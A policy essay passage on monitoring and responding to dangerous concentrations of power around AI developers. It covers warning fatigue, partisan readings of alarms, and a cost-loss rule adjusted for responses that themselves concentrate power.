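In the 11 months before the Somali famine, analysts sent out 78 communications about the worsening situation, according to Oxfam Ireland. Officials may stop noticing even accurate warnings, especially if they don't have to do anything new in response. A power-concentration monitor should publish routine data without comment and raise an alarm only when someone has to do something different. It should close each alarm by publishing what investigators found, so the public can see how often its alarms are right.

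Partisan use may be harder to prevent. *Warning shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that political groups now get such different information that they may no longer interpret a warning the same way. The leader's party will be tempted to dismiss an alarm, and the opposition to exaggerate it. The monitor can make both harder by setting its thresholds before an election and applying them unchanged to whoever wins. The law could also let a minority of legislators demand an inquiry, as a quarter of the members of Germany's Bundestag can, so that the leader's party could not block one by itself.

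### Responses that concentrate power themselves

If a developer had a dangerous private lead, a government might respond by taking control of its models. The government would then hold that lead as well as an army and a police force. The basic cost-loss rule doesn't account for this danger. If permanent loss of democracy counted as a loss of $100 trillion, a response that cost $3 billion would seem worthwhile at a probability of just 0.003%, so almost any rumour could justify emergency powers.

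To correct this, let r be the probability that the response itself leads to the same loss. If the response would otherwise remove the threat completely, acting has an expected cost of C + rL, compared with pL for doing nothing, so the rule becomes p > C/L + r. Acting is worthwhile only if the original threat is more likely than the one the response creates, however large the loss. If giving the executive control of every AI developer carried a 5% risk of permanent one-party rule, a 3% risk from the developers could not justify it.

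Responses that spread power have a much lower r. A legislature could require a second approver for changes to training goals, give a court access to search logs, or divide an essential contract between two suppliers. If an emergency did require stronger powers, the law should make them expire after a short period, such as 60 days, unless the legislature renewed them. It should also bar the executive from using its own unpublished evidence to declare the emergency.
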